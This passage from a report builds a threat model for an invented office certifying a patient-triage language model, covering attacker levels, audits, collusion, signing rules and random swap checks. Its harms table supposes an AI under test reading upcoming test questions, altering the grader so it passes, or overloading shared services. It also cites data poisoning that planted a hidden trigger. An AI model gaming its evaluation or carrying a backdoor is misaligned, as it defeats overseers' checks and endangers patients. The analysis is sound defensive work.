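A hospital can tighten its restrictions as an outage continues instead of applying one rule to every outage. Suppose the certifier signs a new status statement every hour, and each statement is valid for 24 hours. The hospital stores the latest statement and, during an outage, keeps using the AI system normally until that statement expires. For the next two days, a nurse must confirm every patient ranking the system produces. After that, the hospital switches the system off and nurses rank patients themselves.

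The hospital sees 300 emergency patients a day. Assume the following numbers of patients ranked wrongly each day:

| | AI alone | AI with a nurse's check | Nurses alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound AI system | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Faulty AI system | 30 | 9 | 6 |

Here *B* is 6 − 3 = 3 and *H* is 30 − 6 = 24, so if the only choices were to fail open or closed, failing closed would be better when *p* is above 3/27, or about 11%.

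Suppose an attacker blocks every status statement for ten days. In the case where the system is faulty, the certifier revokes the certificate just after the hospital receives its last statement before the block. The table shows the additional errors under each rule, compared with using a sound system normally or switching a faulty one off at once.

| Rule | Faulty system, ten-day blockage | Sound system, ten-day blockage | Sound system, six-hour outage |
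|---|---|---|---|
| Fail open | 240 | 0 | 0 |
| Fail closed immediately | 0 | 30 | 0.75 |
| Staged restrictions | 30 | 21 | 0 |

The staged rule leads to 24 additional errors on the first day and three on each of the next two days if the system is faulty. If the system is sound, the rule leads to three additional errors on each of the last seven days.

In a ten-day blockage, the staged rule causes the fewest errors on average if *p* is between about 9% and 23%. Failing open is better below that range, and failing closed is better above it. A hospital will rarely know *p* that precisely, so it matters more that the staged rule limits the damage to 30 errors instead of 240 and is not triggered by brief faults. If the hospital failed closed immediately, one six-hour outage a month would cause nine additional errors a year, even without an attacker.

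The right grace period depends on the hospital. If its nurses were inexperienced and ranked 15 patients a day wrongly without the AI system, *B* would rise to 12 and *H* would fall to 15. The hospital should then fail closed only if *p* was above 44%, which would justify a longer grace period.

The 24-hour grace period must run from when the certifier signed the statement, not from when it arrived. Otherwise an attacker could restart the grace period by resending an old statement. The hospital also needs a clock that neither the provider nor the cloud host can set back. An explicit revocation should end the grace period and specify whether the whole system must stop or only some of its functions.

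An attack on the certifier itself would be more serious, because every hospital in the country would reach the three-day limit at about the same time. The certifier therefore needs a second site that can sign statements, and the regulator should be able to extend the grace period in an emergency. Attackers would target that power too, because whoever held it could keep a revoked system running. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve enforcement actions, and the same safeguard would suit extensions of the grace period.

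## A worked threat model for an AI certification office

A complete threat model puts all of these attackers and failures in one document. This example covers an invented public body, the Office, which certifies one language model. The model reads nurses' notes and ranks emergency patients by urgency. Its provider runs it on a cloud host's machines. The Office has a test laboratory, a register, five signing officers and a monitor at the host. A separate regulator sets the requirements and can order a revocation.

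The Office first draws the data flows, ranks its assets, lists the actors and what each can reach and do, and writes down the harms. It then chooses defences, records exclusions and sets review dates. If it started with the defences, it would tend to list only the threats that its existing tools can stop.

### Data flows and trust boundaries

Data takes six routes through the system:

1. The provider sends the laboratory its encrypted weights, hidden instructions and settings. The laboratory opens them only inside a TEE and keeps an encrypted copy for later comparison.
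2. The laboratory puts its questions to the model, and a separate machine marks the answers.
3. The laboratory sends the results and the model's hash to the signing officers.
4. The officers sign a certificate and enter it in the register, where hospitals download it along with regular status statements.
5. Hospitals send patient data to the deployed model and receive rankings.
6. The monitor reports which model is running, and the laboratory sends the deployed model surprise questions through an ordinary customer account.

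The start of this process has a precedent. In August, Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind test of a Gemini model with four outside partners, including the benchmark organisation MLCommons.

A trust boundary is a point where data passes from one party's control to another's, and the receiving side has to check whatever crosses it. Most of the boundaries here lie between organisations, but one is inside the laboratory, between the model under test and the machine that marks it. Another surrounds the monitor, which is the Office's software running on the host's hardware.

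### Ranking the assets

The Office ranks its assets by how many patients a loss could harm, then by how long the repair would take. The signing keys come first because a thief can use them to make every hospital accept an untested model. The monitor's reports are second because a false report can hide a model swap for months. The weights are third because their theft may not endanger any patient directly, but nobody can get them back.

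The grader and the unused test questions come next, because the Office can replace them with a few months' work. Vulnerability findings lose most of their value to a thief once the provider repairs the faults. The register is the most visible part of the system, but it ranks last because its entries are public and signed, and any server can hold a copy.

The provider would probably rank its model weights first. The Office should ask the provider, the host and a hospital for their own rankings and record the differences, because each is likely to spend money mainly on protecting what it values.

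### RAND's five attacker levels

The actors, drawn from the cases in earlier sections, are the provider, the cloud host, outside attackers, the AI system, the staff of the Office and the regulator, and the hardware maker. The next step is to decide how strong each one is.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attacks into five levels of operational capacity (OC). Each level includes the abilities of those below it.

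| Level | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One, with limited professional skill | Days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure or access |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own attack infrastructure |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure; an insider has fewer resources but real access |
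| OC4, standard state operation | 100 specialists | A year | Up to $10 million | State resources, such as legal cover and intercepted communications |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000, with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | Access built up over decades |

These definitions are still in use. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report from July, reprints them unchanged and applies them to knowledge such as training methods. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), from August, also describes the five levels as RAND defined them, and mentions an alternative seven-step scale of sophistication that runs from "none" to "strategic".

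RAND designed the levels for the theft of weights and excluded integrity and availability. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) points out that no equivalent framework exists for secret changes to a model. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft from March, covers all three security goals, but only for defence against OC5. Its design requires a network with no outside connection, which would be impossible for a register that hospitals consult every hour. The Office can still use RAND's levels as a rough guide for every kind of harm.

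Money can also be a misleading measure of an attacker. Banerjee and Aarne report that in 2025 one security researcher planted text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model, and that this text later let users bypass the model's safeguards. The physical attacks on TEEs needed less than $1,000 of equipment, which an amateur could afford, but they also required access to the server. The Office therefore has to record access separately from capability.

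AI has made the lower levels stronger than they were in 2024. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) found attacks becoming faster, cheaper and more persistent, but exploiting no new kinds of weakness. Similarly, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes in its model that AI raises the success rate of the three lower tiers of attacker and adds little to state operations, but that automation could greatly increase the number of attempts. RAND's feasibility scores describe a single operation, so they don't account for repeated attempts. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. The Office therefore treats OC3 as its minimum for any attack over a network.

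### A conservative rule with a ceiling

To be conservative without assuming an unlimited attacker, the Office could adopt this rule:

*Start with the strongest capability that someone in the actor's position has demonstrated, or could buy for less than the asset is worth to them. If the evidence is unclear, assume one level more. Write down what evidence would justify going higher.*

The DigiNotar and CISA intrusions both came through software, and a team at OC3 could plausibly have carried out either. The Office assumes OC4, one level higher, for the signing keys because nobody has established whether a state was involved in those intrusions. It assumes OC3 for the register because a state has little reason to spend millions of dollars flooding a public list that hospitals can get elsewhere.

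This could still be too low. RAND warns that most advanced attackers remain undetected for years and that published cases are only a fraction of the total. The experts it consulted agreed much more about OC1 to OC3 than about the two state levels. Moving up one level allows for some of this uncertainty at a cost the Office can estimate. Assuming OC5 everywhere would probably use up the Office's budget before it had tested a model.

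Brass-Gershovich and colleagues support setting the security level separately for each asset. In their example, a company protects its weights to the fourth level and its research methods only to the second.

### How much deception an audit can detect

RAND's levels are less useful for modelling the provider, which does not need to break into its own product. The Office instead needs to know how much deception by the provider its examination could detect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of leading AI companies.

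| Level | Typical length | What it can miss | Ready, as estimated in January 2026 | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Any deliberate concealment | Already | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Long-running concealment, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Collusion between several parties, compromised hardware supply | Possibly early 2027 | Several million dollars a year |
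| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Completely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 | Several million dollars a year |

The dates for the two highest levels depended on large investments starting soon. The levels themselves have not changed since, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) still cited all four in October.

At AAL-2, auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them and that the areas they did not sample resemble those they did. The Office cannot assume this about model swaps, because the provider saves money on every request it sends to a cheaper model. But AAL-3 requires white-box access to all of a company's models and the authority to examine any decision, which may be more than an office that certifies a single product can obtain.

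A sensible compromise is to examine the provider at AAL-2 and add measures from the higher levels in areas where the provider would benefit from deception. The Office could make unannounced inspections, monitor the deployed model continuously, and get its funding from someone other than the provider. It should still issue the certificate at AAL-2, because these additions do not cover the rest of the company.

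### Access and capability

The Office can now describe each actor in a single row.

| Actor | Access at the start | Strength assumed | Limit of the assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Weights, settings and every request to its service | Covert deception, plus OC3 skills against the Office | Cannot open the host's servers without help |
| Cloud host | Machines, network, power and billing records | An employee who can open a server and control its operating system | Managers are not helping the provider, a case the Office treats separately |
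| Outside attacker | The public register and a customer account | OC3, or OC4 against signing keys and weights | No OC5 operation |
| AI system under test | One machine, which the laboratory wipes after each run | Finds unknown software flaws and shares discoveries with its copies | Cannot reach the grader, which the laboratory tests before each round |
| Staff | Part of the question pool, one signing key or the register | One bribed or threatened employee, or a thief with a stolen account | The signing calculation covers several corrupt officers |
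| Hardware maker | Chip designs, firmware and attestation keys | A leaked key, a bad update, or secret government pressure to help against one customer | No deliberate back door in every chip |

RAND's levels do not describe an AI system as an attacker, but Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider, which RAND places at OC3. Their first draft does not yet contain defences specific to such models, so the Office has to rely on the isolation measures drawn from OpenAI's July incident.

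### Eighteen harms

Each cell in the next table describes one concrete event, because a general entry such as "loss of integrity" would not help anyone choose a defence.

| Actor | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Saves the surprise questions and trains its next model on them | Sends hospitals' requests to a cheaper model | Disconnects the monitor during a swap and reports a network fault |
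| Cloud host | A technician extracts the weights from an opened server | The technician steals an attestation key and signs false monitor reports | An administrator suspends the monitor's virtual machine |
| Outside attacker | Steals findings about faults that the provider has not yet repaired | Uses stolen signing keys to certify an untested model | Floods the register so that hospitals miss a revocation |
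| AI system | Finds next month's questions on the laboratory's network | Changes the grader's settings so that it passes | Overloads a shared service and stops all testing |
| Staff | An examiner sells questions to the provider | An officer takes a bribe to approve a model that failed | A clerk holds back a revocation for a week |
| Hardware maker | Hidden access in a chip gives a government the weights | A leaked factory key makes a fake TEE look genuine | A faulty update makes every attestation fail overnight |

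An actor could do much more than the table shows. For example, Banerjee and Aarne cite a study by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. An outsider could do this to the certified model before the provider applies for a certificate. If the provider gets training data or a base model from suppliers, the Office should add a row for them.

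### Collusion between the provider and the host

The provider gains from a model swap, and the host can open the servers. Working together, they have both the motive and the access.

| Goal | What the provider and host could do together |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality | The host reads the monitor's memory and passes the Office's secret inspection settings to the provider |
| Integrity | The provider runs a cheaper model while the host signs reports that the approved one is running |
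| Availability | The host stages a power cut, which gives the provider time to restore the approved model before an inspection |

Collusion can defeat several defences at once. Suppose the monitor and the host's billing data would each miss a swap 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would miss it only 1% of the time. But a host that is helping the provider can falsify both, so the chance of missing the swap could approach 100%.

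Brundage and colleagues say that even AAL-3 cannot detect collusion between several parties, so the Office needs evidence that neither company controls, such as the hospitals' own records of requests and answers. The Office should also require both companies to declare any shared ownership and investments. Where these ties are close, it could insist on a different host or on frequent unannounced visits. AAL-4 includes rewards for whistleblowers, which are well suited to exposing collusion because people at both companies usually have to keep the secret.

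### Staff and hardware makers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted experts, who considered human intelligence, such as bribery and careless conversations, the most important threat. The experts also judged that even an OC1 attacker could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees.

Test questions are especially easy for an employee to leak, because a short conversation is enough. If the Office divides its question pool equally among ten examiners and shows each only their own share, one corrupt examiner can leak at most 10% of the questions. The Office may also detect the leak if the model does much better on that examiner's share than on the rest.

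The Office should require two people to approve any change to the grader or to the monitor's list of approved hashes. Thiergart and colleagues set a similar rule for critical operations on the models they protect. A computer should choose the times of surprise checks, so that no employee knows them in advance and can sell them.

Examiners may also become insiders at the provider. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, recommends giving outside evaluators much the same access to a developer's internal systems and staff as an employee has. This would help an honest examiner find a hidden swap, but would let a corrupt one take the provider's secrets. A waiting period before examiners may work for companies they have examined would reduce one temptation, to go easy on a possible future employer.

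The Office has less influence over hardware makers. Only a few companies supply advanced AI chips, and O'Gara and colleagues name Nvidia as a designer and TSMC as a manufacturer.

In *Part II* of a report on hardware-enabled guarantees, Petrie and Aarne (2025) propose a more open alternative. Outsiders could check its design for back doors, and the hardware would accept a software update only if enough named parties had approved it. They estimate that building such features directly into AI chips and replacing the older chips in frontier development would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the time a manufacturer began work, so the Office needs other defences until then.

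AAL-4 audits include taking sample chips apart to look for tampering. If an attacker has altered only one server in 100, inspecting five at random will miss it 95% of the time. Buying the laboratory's machines anonymously from ordinary stock would be better, because attackers would find them harder to target. For important tests, the Office could also require the results from two makers' hardware to agree.

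### How often to check for a swapped model

A provider can work around any schedule it knows. If the Office checked every tenth day, the provider could run a cheaper model for most of the time between checks. Random checks remove this opportunity.

Suppose that checks come at random, on average once every *m* days, and that each check would detect a swapped model. The chance of catching a swap that lasts *t* days is

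*P* = 1 − e^(−*t*/*m*)

With one check every 10 days on average, the results are:

- 5-day swap: 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 39%
- 30-day swap: 1 − e^(−3) ≈ 95%

The formula holds only if a check is equally likely at any moment, no matter how recent the last one was. A simple approximation is a daily draw with a 10% chance of ordering a check, which would catch the 5-day swap 41% of the time and the 30-day swap 96% of the time.

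The chance of catching a provider depends on the total time it runs the wrong model. A provider that makes six separate 5-day swaps has the same 95% chance of being caught at least once as one that makes a single 30-day swap. To catch a single 5-day swap with 95% probability, the Office would need to check about every 1.7 days, six times as often as before.

A 39% chance of detection may be enough to deter a 5-day swap, because a penalty of only about two and a half times the provider's gain would make the swap unprofitable on average.

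Real checks are less reliable than the formula assumes. If a check detects a swapped model with probability *d*, then *t* becomes *dt* in the formula. At *d* = 50%, the chance of catching a swap falls to 22% if it lasts 5 days and 78% if it lasts 30 days. If *d* is close to zero, as in *API-TAIL*'s hardest case, more frequent checks would waste money. The Office should first measure *d* by staging swaps in its own laboratory, then decide whether to improve the test or run it more often.

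### How many officers must sign

Each of the five officers has a separate signing key, and the Office has to decide how many signatures a valid certificate needs. If it requires too few, an attacker can forge a certificate by corrupting one or two officers, but if it requires too many, a few absences can stop the Office from working.

Assume for each decision that every officer has a 5% chance of being under an attacker's control, and separately a 5% chance of being unable to sign. Assume also that the officers fail independently. With three signatures required, a forgery needs at least three corrupt officers. The probability is

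10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

The factor of 10 is the number of ways to choose three officers from five. The Office can sign unless at least three officers are unavailable, which has the same probability.

| Signatures required | Chance of forgery | Chance that the Office cannot sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
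| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

Requiring all five signatures would nearly eliminate forgery but block almost a quarter of the Office's decisions. Three of five is a good balance when a false certificate and a missed signature are about equally harmful. The 5% figures are illustrative, and the Office should replace them with its own absence records and estimate of corruption.

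The table also treats corruption and absence separately, although a corrupt officer could refuse to sign. If corrupt and absent officers both withhold their signatures, each officer has a 9.75% chance of not signing, and the Office is blocked about 0.8% of the time when three signatures are required.

Different decisions can have different rules, as Petrie and Aarne suggest for updates to their hardware. The Office might require three signatures to issue a certificate but only two to suspend one, because a delay in stopping a dangerous model could injure patients. The Office would then have a 0.003% chance of being unable to suspend a model. But corrupt officers could force a false suspension 2.3% of the time, so a third officer should have to confirm any suspension within a day.

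### When the officers share equipment

All of these figures depend on the officers failing independently. Suppose instead that they all use the same model of signing device, and that there is a 1% chance that an attacker knows a flaw that exposes every key. With three signatures required, the chance of forgery becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0012 ≈ 1.1%

This is almost ten times the earlier figure, and requiring all five signatures would barely help. The same flaw would expose all five keys, so the chance of forgery would still be 1% rather than 0.00003%. A shared power supply or login service can similarly reduce availability. If it has a 1% chance of failing when the officers need it, the Office will be unable to sign at least 1% of the time, whichever rule it uses.

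The Office can reduce the danger by buying devices from three makers, with no more than two officers using the same product. An attacker who breaks one product then gets at most two signatures and still needs at least one more. If each product has a separate 1% chance of a flaw that exposes its users' keys, the chance of forgery falls to about 0.44%, even though three products could now have a flaw. That is still nearly four times the 0.12% for fully independent officers.

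If all five officers rely on the same summary of the test results and someone has falsified it, they may all sign in good faith. At AAL-4, separate teams verify the evidence with "no shared dependencies". A small office could at least have two officers work from the original test records, each receiving them by a different route.

The officers also have to understand what they read. According to *Comprehension Audits*, nobody had proposed auditing the understanding of the people involved. The Office could test its officers by occasionally giving them a case with a serious planted error, in a practice system that cannot issue real certificates. If all five approve it, requiring five signatures doesn't give much protection.

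### Exclusions and who carries the risk

A threat model cannot cover everything, but excluding an attack does not remove the risk. The Office therefore names a party to bear each remaining risk and gets that party's written agreement.

| Exclusion | Reason | Who carries the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| An OC5 attack on the signing keys | The Office cannot provide the necessary buildings and staff vetting | The national cyber agency, which agrees to investigate and help replace the keys |
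| A back door in every chip of one type | The Office cannot inspect the full design | The regulator, which approved that type of chip |
| Physical attacks on deployed servers between inspections | Nobody from the Office can watch every machine | The regulator, which sets the number of inspections and pays for them |
| Errors on patients unlike those in the test | The certificate covers a named population | Each hospital, which checks that its patients match |
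| A register outage of more than three days | The Office can afford only one backup site | Each hospital, which keeps enough nurses to rank patients without the AI system |

No party should accept a risk that it could cause. Unlike MITRE, the Office cannot leave physical security to the host, because the Office lists the host as a possible attacker. If the Office cannot find a suitable party willing to accept a risk, it cannot validly exclude that risk. It must then add a defence or narrow the certificate, for example by restricting the model to hosts that the Office can inspect.

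A hospital can agree to pay for extra nurses, but it cannot accept an injury on a patient's behalf. The Office should therefore publish the exclusions next to the certificate in plain language, leaving out only details that would help an attacker.

### Review dates

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they are valid and lapse when an important condition no longer holds. The threat model needs the same treatment. If the Office adopts it on 1 January 2027, it could set these dates:

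- **1 April 2027, then every three months:** attacker levels. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, from December 2026, warns that progress in frontier AI is changing the risk for all organisations.
- **1 July 2027:** the assurance level, since AAL-3 may be practical by then.
- **1 January 2028:** the whole model, including whether AAL-4 methods are ready.

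Events that should prompt an immediate review include a new attack on a TEE that the Office uses, an investment by the host in the provider, an unexplained gap in monitoring and the departure of a signing officer. A new version of the AI model should also prompt one, even if the provider calls it minor.

Each assumption should have a named employee responsible for reviewing it. If a review of an attacker level is late, the Office should assume an attacker one level stronger until the review is complete. For the register, that would mean planning for OC4 instead of OC3. The extra cost would give managers a reason to finish the review.
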